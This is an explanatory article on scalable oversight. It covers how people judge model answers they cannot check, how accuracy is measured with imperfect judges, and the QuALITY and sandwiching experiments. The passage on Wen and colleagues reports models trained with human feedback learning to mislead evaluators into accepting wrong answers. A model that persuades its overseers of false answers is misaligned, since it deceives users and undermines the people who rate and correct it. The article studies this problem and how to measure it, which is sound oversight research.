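# Trusting model answers to hard questions that people cannot reliably check

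## Answers a person cannot check

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, answer questions about law, medicine, mathematics and the contents of long documents, and somebody has to decide whether the answers are right. That person can look up or work out the answer to an easy question. On a hard question, the model may be right more often than the person judging it, in which case the person's approval is weak evidence that the answer is true. Researchers mostly study this problem with questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers from the people judging and count the mistakes afterwards.

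*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment, run largely at New York University, that included one such question. People were asked what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, the retired space pilot in Mack Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963). One answer was that he had no idea anyone would treat him as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, a smart hotel bar. Another was his quaint behaviour at the banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch. The first answer is correct.

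People had unlimited time to study the question and the two answers. They then had 90 seconds with the passage (most were about 5,000 words long) and, next to each answer, an argument of at most 500 characters with one to three short quotations, chosen by a writer who knew the text. After that the material disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a thorough reading of such a story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes.

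The argument for the banquet is that Si's superiors prized money and symbols of prestige, while Si cared nothing for gold watches and wanted only enough to live on. It is a rather good argument, and the lines that support it are all in the story: Si "didn't have their standards", he thought it better to retire on a small income than to fly two or three more trips, and he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward".

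The full passage gives a different picture of Si. The quotation about a tangible reward stops mid-sentence, just before Reynolds explains that Si had in mind a few shares to add to his portfolio. (The missing words would have fitted within the 250-character limit for quotations.) Si refuses further trips largely because he dreads "space cafard", a madness that comes over pilots alone in a cramped ship. He is "grinning inwardly" during the speeches because he has enough money to live on and his employers can no longer make him fly. The word "quaintness" describes the watch. The best evidence for the right answer comes from the bar, where Si looks around for celebrities and is disappointed to find none. When a woman recognises him and admires his six voyages, he answers "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon. The quotations that the judges saw for that answer left out these lines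 and instead showed Si enjoying his drink, admitting to his space pin and admiring the woman.

So without anyone having to invent anything, the evidence for the wrong answer looked better than it was, and the right answer had less support than the story could have supplied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it even when each statement would survive a check. A sharp judge could have caught the problem, since clicking a quotation scrolled the passage to the right place and the grinning is only a few paragraphs later. But that judge also had two arguments and six quotations to read, and no reason to suspect that sentence over any other.

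### Answering, marking, and marking with help

A *judge* is the person, or the weaker model, who decides whether an answer is right or which of several answers is. Researchers score both judges and models against an *answer key*, a list of reference answers usually written by people. The question about Si comes from a draft of *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions on long texts. Its key records the majority vote of people who read the whole passage with no time limit.

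*Multiple-choice accuracy* is the share of questions on which the chosen option matches the answer key. It means little without the *chance level*, the average accuracy of picking at random. QuALITY questions have four options, so chance is 25%. The judges of Si's character saw only two options, so their chance level was 50%. A score of 60% is well above chance with four options but only a little above it with two.

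It is easy to run together three tasks that a person might perform on the same question:

- **Answering alone.** The person gets the question and whatever text belongs to it, and produces or picks an answer.
- **Marking an answer.** The person sees an answer that somebody else has given and accepts or rejects it.
- **Marking with help.** The person does the same marking but also has quotations, an argument, a critic's objections or an assistant to question.

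Skill at one of these tasks is a poor guide to skill at another. A proposed answer can make the work easier by showing the judge where to look. Anyone who sees the words "Kudos Room", for example, can search the passage for them. It can also make the work harder, because a plausible answer is difficult to put out of mind. Help can have either effect too. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had only the passage with judges who also had quotations, and with judges who had arguments as well, and found that the quotations helped but the arguments did not. A claim that "people get this kind of question right 70% of the time" is therefore hard to use without knowing which task those people were doing.

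*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) briefly argues that picking the better of two answers is strictly easier than judging whether a single answer is correct. Anyone who can verify answers can check the options one at a time until one passes, but someone who can tell which option is better may still be unable to tell whether a single answer is correct. The judges in the NYU experiment knew that one of their two options was right, whereas a person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, with no guarantee that it is right.

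### When checking is easier than answering

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260", which Scientific American covered in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from an old public challenge, the product of two very large primes. Finding the factors took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. A laptop can check them instantly with one division. If the remainder is zero, the claim is true, no matter how honest Lu is or how reliable the AI coding agents were that helped speed up the software.

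Smaller problems can also be easier to check than to solve. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses sets of linear equations with up to eight unknowns. To solve one, a person has to eliminate the unknowns step by step. To refute a wrong solution, they only have to put its values into an equation and find that the two sides don't match. The wrong solutions are near misses, with every value off by one or two, but in the largest systems each fails at least seven of the eight equations, so checking almost any one of them is enough to refute it. Confirming a correct solution takes more work because all eight equations have to be checked, but eight substitutions are still far less work than a full elimination.

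Some questions about the world are hard to answer but easy to check. Identifying a video game from only a few facts, such as its release year and an entry in a record book, may take a long search, but a few simple look-ups will test a candidate, as *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out. An answer about a text is similarly easy to check when a quotation settles it. If the question had been what keeps Si's gold watch wound, a judge would only need to read the one sentence about its "free swinging rotor" and find it in the passage.

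In all these cases the judge already has the skills to run the test, and nothing they have left unread is likely to overturn the result. The second condition does not hold for an interpretation of a long text. No sentence in the story states which scene shows humbleness, so a judge has to compare scenes and be fairly sure that the remaining pages contain nothing that would change the conclusion. A quotation can prove that certain words are in the text, but it does not by itself prove that the answer follows from them. The sentence about the tangible reward shows how much can depend on where the quotation ends.

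The unread part can extend beyond the dataset's own passage. The copy of the passage in the QuALITY data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, breaks off while Si is still in the bar. Later in the full story, Si's employers turn out to have hired the admiring woman to separate him from his savings. The argument for the right answer relies on how star-struck she seems, but she was acting. The answer is probably still right, since Si did not expect anyone to recognise him. However, a determined reader could challenge it using the shorter passage alone, where Si pins on his space badge before going out because he thinks a bit of prestige never hurts.

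A specialist claim without a source is also hard to check, because checking it can take specialist knowledge, and a person with that knowledge would often have no need to ask. Bowman and colleagues use an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media. A layperson cannot test its advice the way one tests a solution by substituting it into an equation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that a finished Sudoku is quick to check, but that for some other tasks, verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

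*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this harder situation is close to the normal one. Much of the theory of supervising strong AI assumes that problems have a structure that lets a weak checker certify the answer, as in the factoring case. The paper objects that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. This is an argument about where AI is heading, not a measurement. If it is right, though, factoring is a misleading example, because a learned fact need not come with a short proof.

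Producing an answer is occasionally easier than checking one. Anyone can draw two networks of points and lines that differ in structure, for instance by giving one an extra line, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by someone else have the same structure can be very hard. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* uses this example to argue that when a question has many correct answers, producing one may take less skill than judging a borderline case.

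### Where the gap comes from and whom it affects

The *verification gap* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly minus the share of the same questions on which the judge's decision agrees with the key. It is easily confused with the "generation-verification gap", a term that *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces through several uses. That term usually means that a model is better at verifying outputs than at producing them, just as people can recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to write like him. The verification gap compares the model with a separate judge, and it is large when the judge is the weaker of the two.

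A judge can be marked wrong for several reasons. The judge may have too little time, such as 90 seconds for a story that takes at least 15 minutes to read. The judge may lack the knowledge to answer a professional exam question, and more time will not help much with that. The answer may come without evidence, leaving the judge nothing to look up. A wrong answer may be persuasive, and the NYU experiment encouraged this by paying its writers 50 cents when a judge chose their argument for a wrong answer but only 10 cents when the answer was right. Finally, the answer key may be faulty, so that a judge who chose the right answer is marked wrong.

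*Scalable oversight* research looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors. It has often concentrated on training, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. That person can go wrong by believing a false answer or rejecting a true one. They may not notice either mistake at the time, and a convincing explanation makes a false answer harder to spot. They can still put off the decision, or ask an expert when the stakes justify it.

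Developers have a different problem, because they often use human approval to train the model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly. This rewards correct answers when the raters can tell right from wrong. If they accept right and wrong answers equally often, their ratings carry no information about correctness, and if they rate persuasive wrong answers higher, training pushes the model towards those. A systematic mistake among raters can therefore affect the answers all later users get, while a user's mistake affects only one answer.

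*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives an example in which people could easily be unable to check a model's answers. A developer wants to train a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and determine which laws the company has broken. To be sure of a verdict, a rater would have to work through the records and know the law, and the developer needs a large number of verdicts. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim of scalable oversight as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* puts more weight on efficiency. The overseer should be able to evaluate and steer the stronger system with far fewer resources, even when they could not reproduce its reasoning. Most proposals use AI models to help the overseer. In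 debate, for example, two informed parties argue for different answers before a less informed judge. But the judge may have no more reason to trust the helper than the model that gave the answer.

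## Measuring the gap between the model's accuracy and the judge's

To find out whether a model helps a judge, a tester needs three scores on the same questions, graded against the same trusted answer key: the model alone, the judge alone, and the judge with the model's help. If the questions differ, the differences in score may only reflect how hard each set was.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, and people who questioned the model still scored below it. The researchers gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They chose the questions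 so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right, which set model accuracy at 75%. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, so the verification gap shrank from 20 points to 4.

That is a large improvement, but anyone who had accepted all of the model's answers would have scored 75%. Judging improves the final answers only if the aided judge is more accurate than the model. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 data and suggested a reason for the better result there. Participants may have answered the factual exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never spots a bad argument, but it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

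A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. The other 120 failed to overturn the model's mistake, a false acceptance rate of about 62%. The participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. Someone who only counted acceptances would have put the model's accuracy at about 77%, which is very close to the truth, but only because the right answers that participants rejected happened to roughly balance the wrong ones they accepted.

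So the tester should record four counts: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. A faulty answer key will put some answers in the wrong column. The tester should also save the model's answer and show the judge that exact text. In 20 of the 72 successes above, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation after getting it wrong earlier, so those participants had agreed with the model without catching an error.

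### What an acceptance or a rejection is worth

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. A share *a* of the answers are right, and the judge accepts *s* of those. The remaining 1 − *a* are wrong, and the judge accepts *f* of those. Human-judged accuracy, *q*, is the sum of the two:

*q* = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and that the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Out of 400 answers, the judge would sort them like this:

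| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The judge marks 280 of the model's 400 answers as right, or 70%, which is 20 points below the model's actual accuracy of 90%. The judge's decisions match the answer key on 300 of the 400 answers, or 75%, so the verification gap (the model's accuracy minus the judge's) is 15 points.

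An accepted answer is right 270 times out of 280, or 96% of the time. A rejected answer is still right 90 times out of 120, or 75%. Most of this fairly good judge's rejections are mistakes because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so even a modest error rate on the right answers produces more rejections than the wrong answers do. If the same judge marked a model that was right only half the time, an accepted answer would be right 75% of the time and a rejected one 25%. Interpreting a rejection therefore requires some idea of how good the model is.

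A judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above that threshold. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work this out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that are themselves language models, but the algebra is the same for people. The threshold is 75% for a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 50% for the judge in the table. A judge who accepts everything gives every model a score of 100%.

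Imperfect judging also shrinks the measured differences between models. If *s* and *f* stay the same, the judged accuracy changes by *s* − *f* times the change in the model's real accuracy. Here *s* − *f* is 0.5, so a real improvement of ten points would look like five.

### When to overrule the model

Overruling the model on all 120 answers the judge rejected would lower accuracy from 90% to 75%. Those answers include 30 of the model's 40 mistakes, but the other 90 are correct. On two-option questions, overruling the model means switching to the other option, which would correct the 30 mistakes and spoil the 90 correct answers.

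The general rule is simple if the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, so that *s* and 1 − *f* are both equal to some number *h*. Overruling corrects a share (1 − *a*)·*h* of all answers and spoils a share *a*·(1 − *h*). The first is larger only if

*h* − *a*·*h* > *a* − *a*·*h*

and therefore only if *h* > *a*. With no other information, a judge should overrule the model only if the judge is the more accurate of the two. People can easily be on the wrong side of this rule, as when Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured 75.1% accuracy for individual human raters and 87.7% for an AI rater checking the same sentences.

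The condition about other information matters a lot in practice. A judge who is right 75% of the time overall may almost always be right on questions about their own job, and may know which questions those are. The right comparison is then between the judge's accuracy and the model's on those questions alone. When a question has more than two options, the judge needs stronger evidence to override the model, because rejecting its answer doesn't tell the judge which of the others to choose.

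A rejection can be useful even when it would be wrong to overrule the model. If an expert who always found the right answer took over the 120 rejected questions, they would correct 30 of the 40 mistakes while looking at only 30% of the questions, and accuracy would rise to 97.5%.

### Shared mistakes and persuasive wording

The calculation so far used a judge whose mistakes were independent of the model's. Often the only figure available is the judge's accuracy when answering alone, which isn't enough to work out *s* and *f*. Suppose a judge working alone gets 75% of the 400 two-option questions right, and so makes 100 mistakes. If these were independent of the model's mistakes, about 10 would be on the 40 questions the model got wrong, as in the table. But some questions are hard for everyone, so suppose instead that 30 of the judge's mistakes are on those 40 questions.

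The judge now accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 70 right ones. An accepted answer is right 91% of the time (290 out of 320), and a rejected answer is right 88% of the time (70 out of 80). The judge is as accurate as before, but its approval now adds almost no information, since the model was right 90% of the time anyway. Overruling the model whenever the judge rejects its answer would still bring accuracy down to 75%. When the judge's error rates are unequal, the rule is to compare *a* with the judge's accuracy, *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *f*), measured with the model's answer in view. The main harm from shared mistakes is that the judge can no longer separate answers that are probably safe from answers that need another look.

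Language models used as judges share many mistakes with the models they mark. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the key for marking others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

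More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on one test of judging, where zero would mean unrelated errors. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07, although the leading models' accuracy advantage mostly disappeared on a second test. A second opinion from a different company's best model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

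People can also pick up mistakes from the answer they are supposed to be checking. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model multiplied the odds that participants gave to its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Researchers who measure people alone and assume that they will be equally accurate with the model's answer in front of them would miss this effect.

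The wording of the model's argument matters too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a QuALITY question reduced to two options, using the passage and the model's argument. In one version of the experiment, the training reward imitated people's verdicts on such arguments. The model barely became more accurate, but the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues calculated both rates on questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

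A more general reward, based on users' preferences in an online chatbot comparison, had a similar effect, raising false acceptances from 46.7% to 70.2%. False acceptances also rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on a programming task in which evaluators could write and run their own tests. The question-answering model was small even for its time, so these exact figures may not hold for current models. But they show that *s* and *f* depend on the model as well as the judge, so both need to be measured again for each new version of the model.

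### Recovering the model's accuracy from the judge's marks

If *s* and *f* are known, the formula for *q* can be turned around to estimate the model's accuracy:

*a* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the worked case this gives (0.70 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.90, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model answers.

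The corrected estimate is much noisier. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) divided by *s* − *f*, where *n* is the number of answers judged. For 100 answers in the worked case, that is 0.046/0.5, or about 9 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 72% to the 100% ceiling. Marking the same 100 answers directly against a trusted key would give a standard error of 3 points, so 100 marks from this judge give about the same precision as 11 marks from the key.

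The 9-point figure is correct only if *s* and *f* are known exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, answers that have both a judge's mark and a trusted one. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the set, the standard error in the worked case grows to about 12 points, and judging more new answers can't bring it below about 8. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from *s*, because most of the model's answers are right. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten right and ten wrong answers, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

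In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, 95% intervals built this way contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected figure almost never did. The calibrated intervals can be wide, though. On a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

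The correction becomes unreliable as *s* approaches *f*. The judge with the 30 shared mistakes accepts 81% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. Dividing by this difference of less than 0.06 gives a standard error of 72 points for 100 answers, which is too large to be useful. If *s* and *f* are equal, the judge accepts the same share of answers whatever the model's accuracy, so the accuracy cannot be recovered from that share. When they are close, small errors in the calibration set can even change the sign of the denominator, *s* − *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and treats *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, as a standard summary of the judge's quality. An estimate below 0% or far above 100% is a good sign that the calibration has failed.

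If trusted labels are available for calibrating a judge, it is often better to use them to mark the model directly. Lee and colleagues work out when it is better to use a fixed number of labels to calibrate a judge, which can then mark unlimited new answers. Their condition implies that a judge with equal error rates must be right at least 85% of the time for calibration ever to be better, and about 93% of the time if the model's accuracy is 90%. The judge in the worked case is far less accurate than that. None of the seven model judges they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition either, though one did on an easier benchmark.

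The correction is more attractive when nobody can supply trusted labels for the questions that matter, but *s* and *f* then have to come from other questions with known answers, which may well be easier. Calibrating on easier questions can make the correction underestimate good models and overestimate bad ones. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on the calibration questions, but 75% and 25% on the questions at issue. It then accepts 70% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and the correction turns this into (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%. For a model that is right only 30% of the time, the same mistake gives 37.5%.

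Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate even when the model is right more often on one set of questions than the other, provided that the judge's *s* and *f* are the same on both. Several alternative methods become less accurate in that situation. It is hard to check whether *s* and *f* are the same on both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from 164 pairs of comments on scientific papers and applies them to 65,704 pairs. It lists as a limitation that the rates may not be constant across the full set.

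Estimating *s* and *f* separately for different kinds of answer, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes, is a partial remedy if the known questions include some of every kind. If none of the known questions is as hard as the questions at issue, splitting them up can't supply the missing evidence. Paying experts to settle even a small random sample of the questions at issue would help more.

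### When experts can only rule an option out

Some questions are so broad that no single expert can answer them, but an expert can still rule out one option. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

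The procedure needs a multiple-choice question with *K* ≥ 3 options and an expert responsible for each option. The person running the test picks one expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is correct. A yes settles the question, while a no rules out that option. Because the expert was picked at random, each wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

If the experts make no mistakes, a model that has the right answer can never have chosen the option ruled out. A model with a wrong answer has chosen it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), since that is the chance that the random draw landed on its particular mistake. Let *r* be the rate at which the model chose the option ruled out. Then *r* = (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1), and so

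*a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)·*r*

If a model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate doesn't identify which of the other answers are wrong, so it is much more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

Each of these judgments carries less information than a full answer, so the tester needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* times as many to get the same precision, where *K* is the number of options and *a* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.2 times as many for four options and a model that is right 90% of the time, and more than 11 times as many for ten options and a model that is right 78% of the time.

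Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, creating the "not this one" judgments from the answer keys. On 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, its accuracy estimates averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full key, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across three runs. With enough extra judgments to match the precision of ordinary labels, the average was 75.7% and the standard deviation was about 2 points. On four-option medical exam questions, 300 judgments gave 92.7%, the same as the full key. When the task was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the method gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%, although a larger set of reports reduced the noise considerably.

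Combining the two kinds of label usually worked better than either alone. Across five tests, the combined estimate differed from the full-key figure by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out options to score candidates in an automated search for better ways of prompting a model, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. These results support the algebra and suggest that the weaker labels contain a usable signal. No specialists took part, so the results don't show how well they would do.

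The main danger is that experts may not choose the ruled-out option at random. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on four-option questions. If experts always rule out the least plausible option, the model may have picked that option in only 5% of its mistakes. Then *r* is 2%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 94%. If they always rule out the most tempting wrong option, and the model picked it in 70% of its mistakes, *r* is 28% and the formula gives 16%.

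People do have preferences of this kind. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed online workers a picture with four randomly chosen labels and asked for one that did not apply. On one set of pictures, the workers favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but they tended to pick animal labels when the picture showed a vehicle. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the overall imbalance in that set as relatively low. The dependence on the true answer is more worrying here, because it suggests that people rule out whatever is most obviously wrong, which a good model would seldom choose.

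Drawing the expert at random avoids the problem only if every option has an expert and every expert answers when asked. If the experts on the difficult options keep saying they aren't sure, and the tester drops those questions, the remaining judgments are no longer a random sample.

Experts' mistakes also distort the estimate. The workers in the picture experiments ruled out the correct label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time. If experts do so 4% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions would appear to have about 80%. With ten options it would appear to have 58%, because the formula multiplies every such mistake by nine. The random draw provides a partial check, since it produces some yes answers as well as noes. The tester can score the model as usual on the questions that got a yes. If the two estimates differ by more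 than chance allows, either the experts are making mistakes or the ruled-out options aren't random.

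## Setting the time limit

A tester can make almost any question about a long text hard to judge by giving people less time. This lets researchers create judges who know less than the model without needing obscure subjects or specialist knowledge. It also means that the size of the verification gap depends partly on the time limit the tester chose.

### How QuALITY used a clock to find hard questions

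Pang and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer by skimming or searching for a keyword. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and tested every question on people with and without a time limit.

In the timed test, a worker read the question and its four options for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to reveal the passage. They had 40 seconds to skim or search it before it disappeared, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Five people did this for each question, and a blank answer counted as wrong.

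In the untimed test, three or five people read the whole passage and answered all the questions about it. The answer key is the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620. They labelled 49.9% of the remaining questions HARD because at least three of the five timed workers had got them wrong.

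To find out how well careful people do, the researchers then gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, with no time limit. Their majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. The best models of 2021 scored 55.4% and 46.7%. Clues in the wording accounted for much of even those scores, since one model got 43.3% without seeing the passage.

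The timed workers did badly on HARD questions because Pang and colleagues chose questions that most of those workers had answered incorrectly. At most two of the five could be right on any of them, so the group's accuracy on that half of the dataset could not have exceeded 40%, however good they were. Citing their failure as evidence that people can't answer such questions in 45 seconds would be circular. The selection rule did not determine the share of HARD questions, which was 49.9%, but the writers earned an extra $1.20 for each valid question that most timed workers got wrong, so the share partly reflects how good the writers were at earning the bonus.

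Some questions also became HARD through bad luck. If every timed worker had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, half the questions would still get the HARD label, and the workers whose answers set the labels would average only 31% on them. A new group with the same time limit would score 50%. The real label isn't pure luck, because untimed readers and models also do worse on HARD questions. But measuring how well hurried people do on these questions requires testing new people.

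Practice also affects how well workers do under a time limit. The timed workers' average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers found better ways to search. A question labeled HARD in an early round might not have been labeled HARD in a later one.

Later studies often take the label as given. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which trains models to debate, uses only HARD questions and reduces each to two options, the right answer and the next wrong one in the list. But the timed workers had four options, and the one that misled them may be one of the two that the study dropped, so the shortened question could be much easier than its label suggests.

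### Models have caught up with careful readers

QuALITY is no longer hard for good models. Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5% after seeing one example, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). That is close to the human score of 93.5%, which comes from the combined vote of three readers. Individual untimed readers agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time during the main data collection, and this slightly overstates their accuracy because their votes had helped to set the key.

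The best system on the official leaderboard, which Pang and colleagues last updated in September 2024, scores lower, at 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD questions. The leaderboard is a poor guide to the state of the art because it doesn't include Claude 3 Opus.

Small models now do well on QuALITY too. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) reports 71.1% for Qwen3-4B, and *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) reports 70.6% for Gemma-3-12B. Both models are openly available and were given the full text. *PEEK* (2026) rejected QuALITY as too short and too simple to test its method.

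Some recent scores depend on how well a search system finds the relevant text, as well as how well the model reads it. In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the much newer GPT-5.5 with six systems that search a text and pass selected material to the model. Its accuracy ranged from 64.2% to 86.2% depending on the search system. A low score may only mean that the search missed the important scene.

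The dataset remains popular for experiments on supervision, however. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes its reading task as not particularly complex, but well suited to simulating a difference in ability. Researchers can give the model the whole story while allowing the judge only a few minutes to read it, or no access at all.

### Sandwiching

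Bowman and colleagues used a five-minute version of QuALITY to test *sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. At the end, the experts check how well the non-experts did. The non-experts are thus in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all experts, except that the experts can still tell how often they were wrong.

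The 2022 experiment simplified this by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of the experts.

It used two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice exams, at levels from high school to professional qualifications. Participants had no time limit on these questions but often lacked the knowledge to answer them. On QuALITY, they had the ability to answer but only five minutes per question. The clock started when they opened the task, so the five minutes included reading the question and waiting for the assistant's replies.

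Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then another 100 alone. The assistant had the story but not the question or the options, unless the participant typed them in. Participants could reset the conversation when they suspected that the assistant was sticking to an earlier mistake. The instructions for QuALITY warned participants that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right.

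| | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

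The time limit applied only to people, and the readers in the last row were untimed. In its best condition, the model reasoned step by step 20 times, and a second model picked which reasoning to use. The weighted vote combined four people's answers and gave more weight to the more confident people.

With the model's help, the average person scored about ten points higher than the best model condition on both tasks, and on QuALITY, 28 points higher than people working alone. These comparisons used different questions, because the model answered the full validation sets while the people answered two separate samples of 100. Samples of that size typically differ by around 5 points by chance, which is far too little to explain the 28-point gain but makes the lead over the model less certain.

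Combining four people's votes raised accuracy on QuALITY by 9 points, from 77% to 86%, when they had the assistant, and hardly at all when they didn't. One plausible explanation is that people with the assistant found different evidence, whereas four people who each skimmed the story may all have missed the same scene. Anyone deciding alone can expect accuracy closer to 77% than 86%. Four people working for five minutes each also use 20 minutes in total, about as long as one person would need to read the story properly.

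#### Who counts as a non-expert

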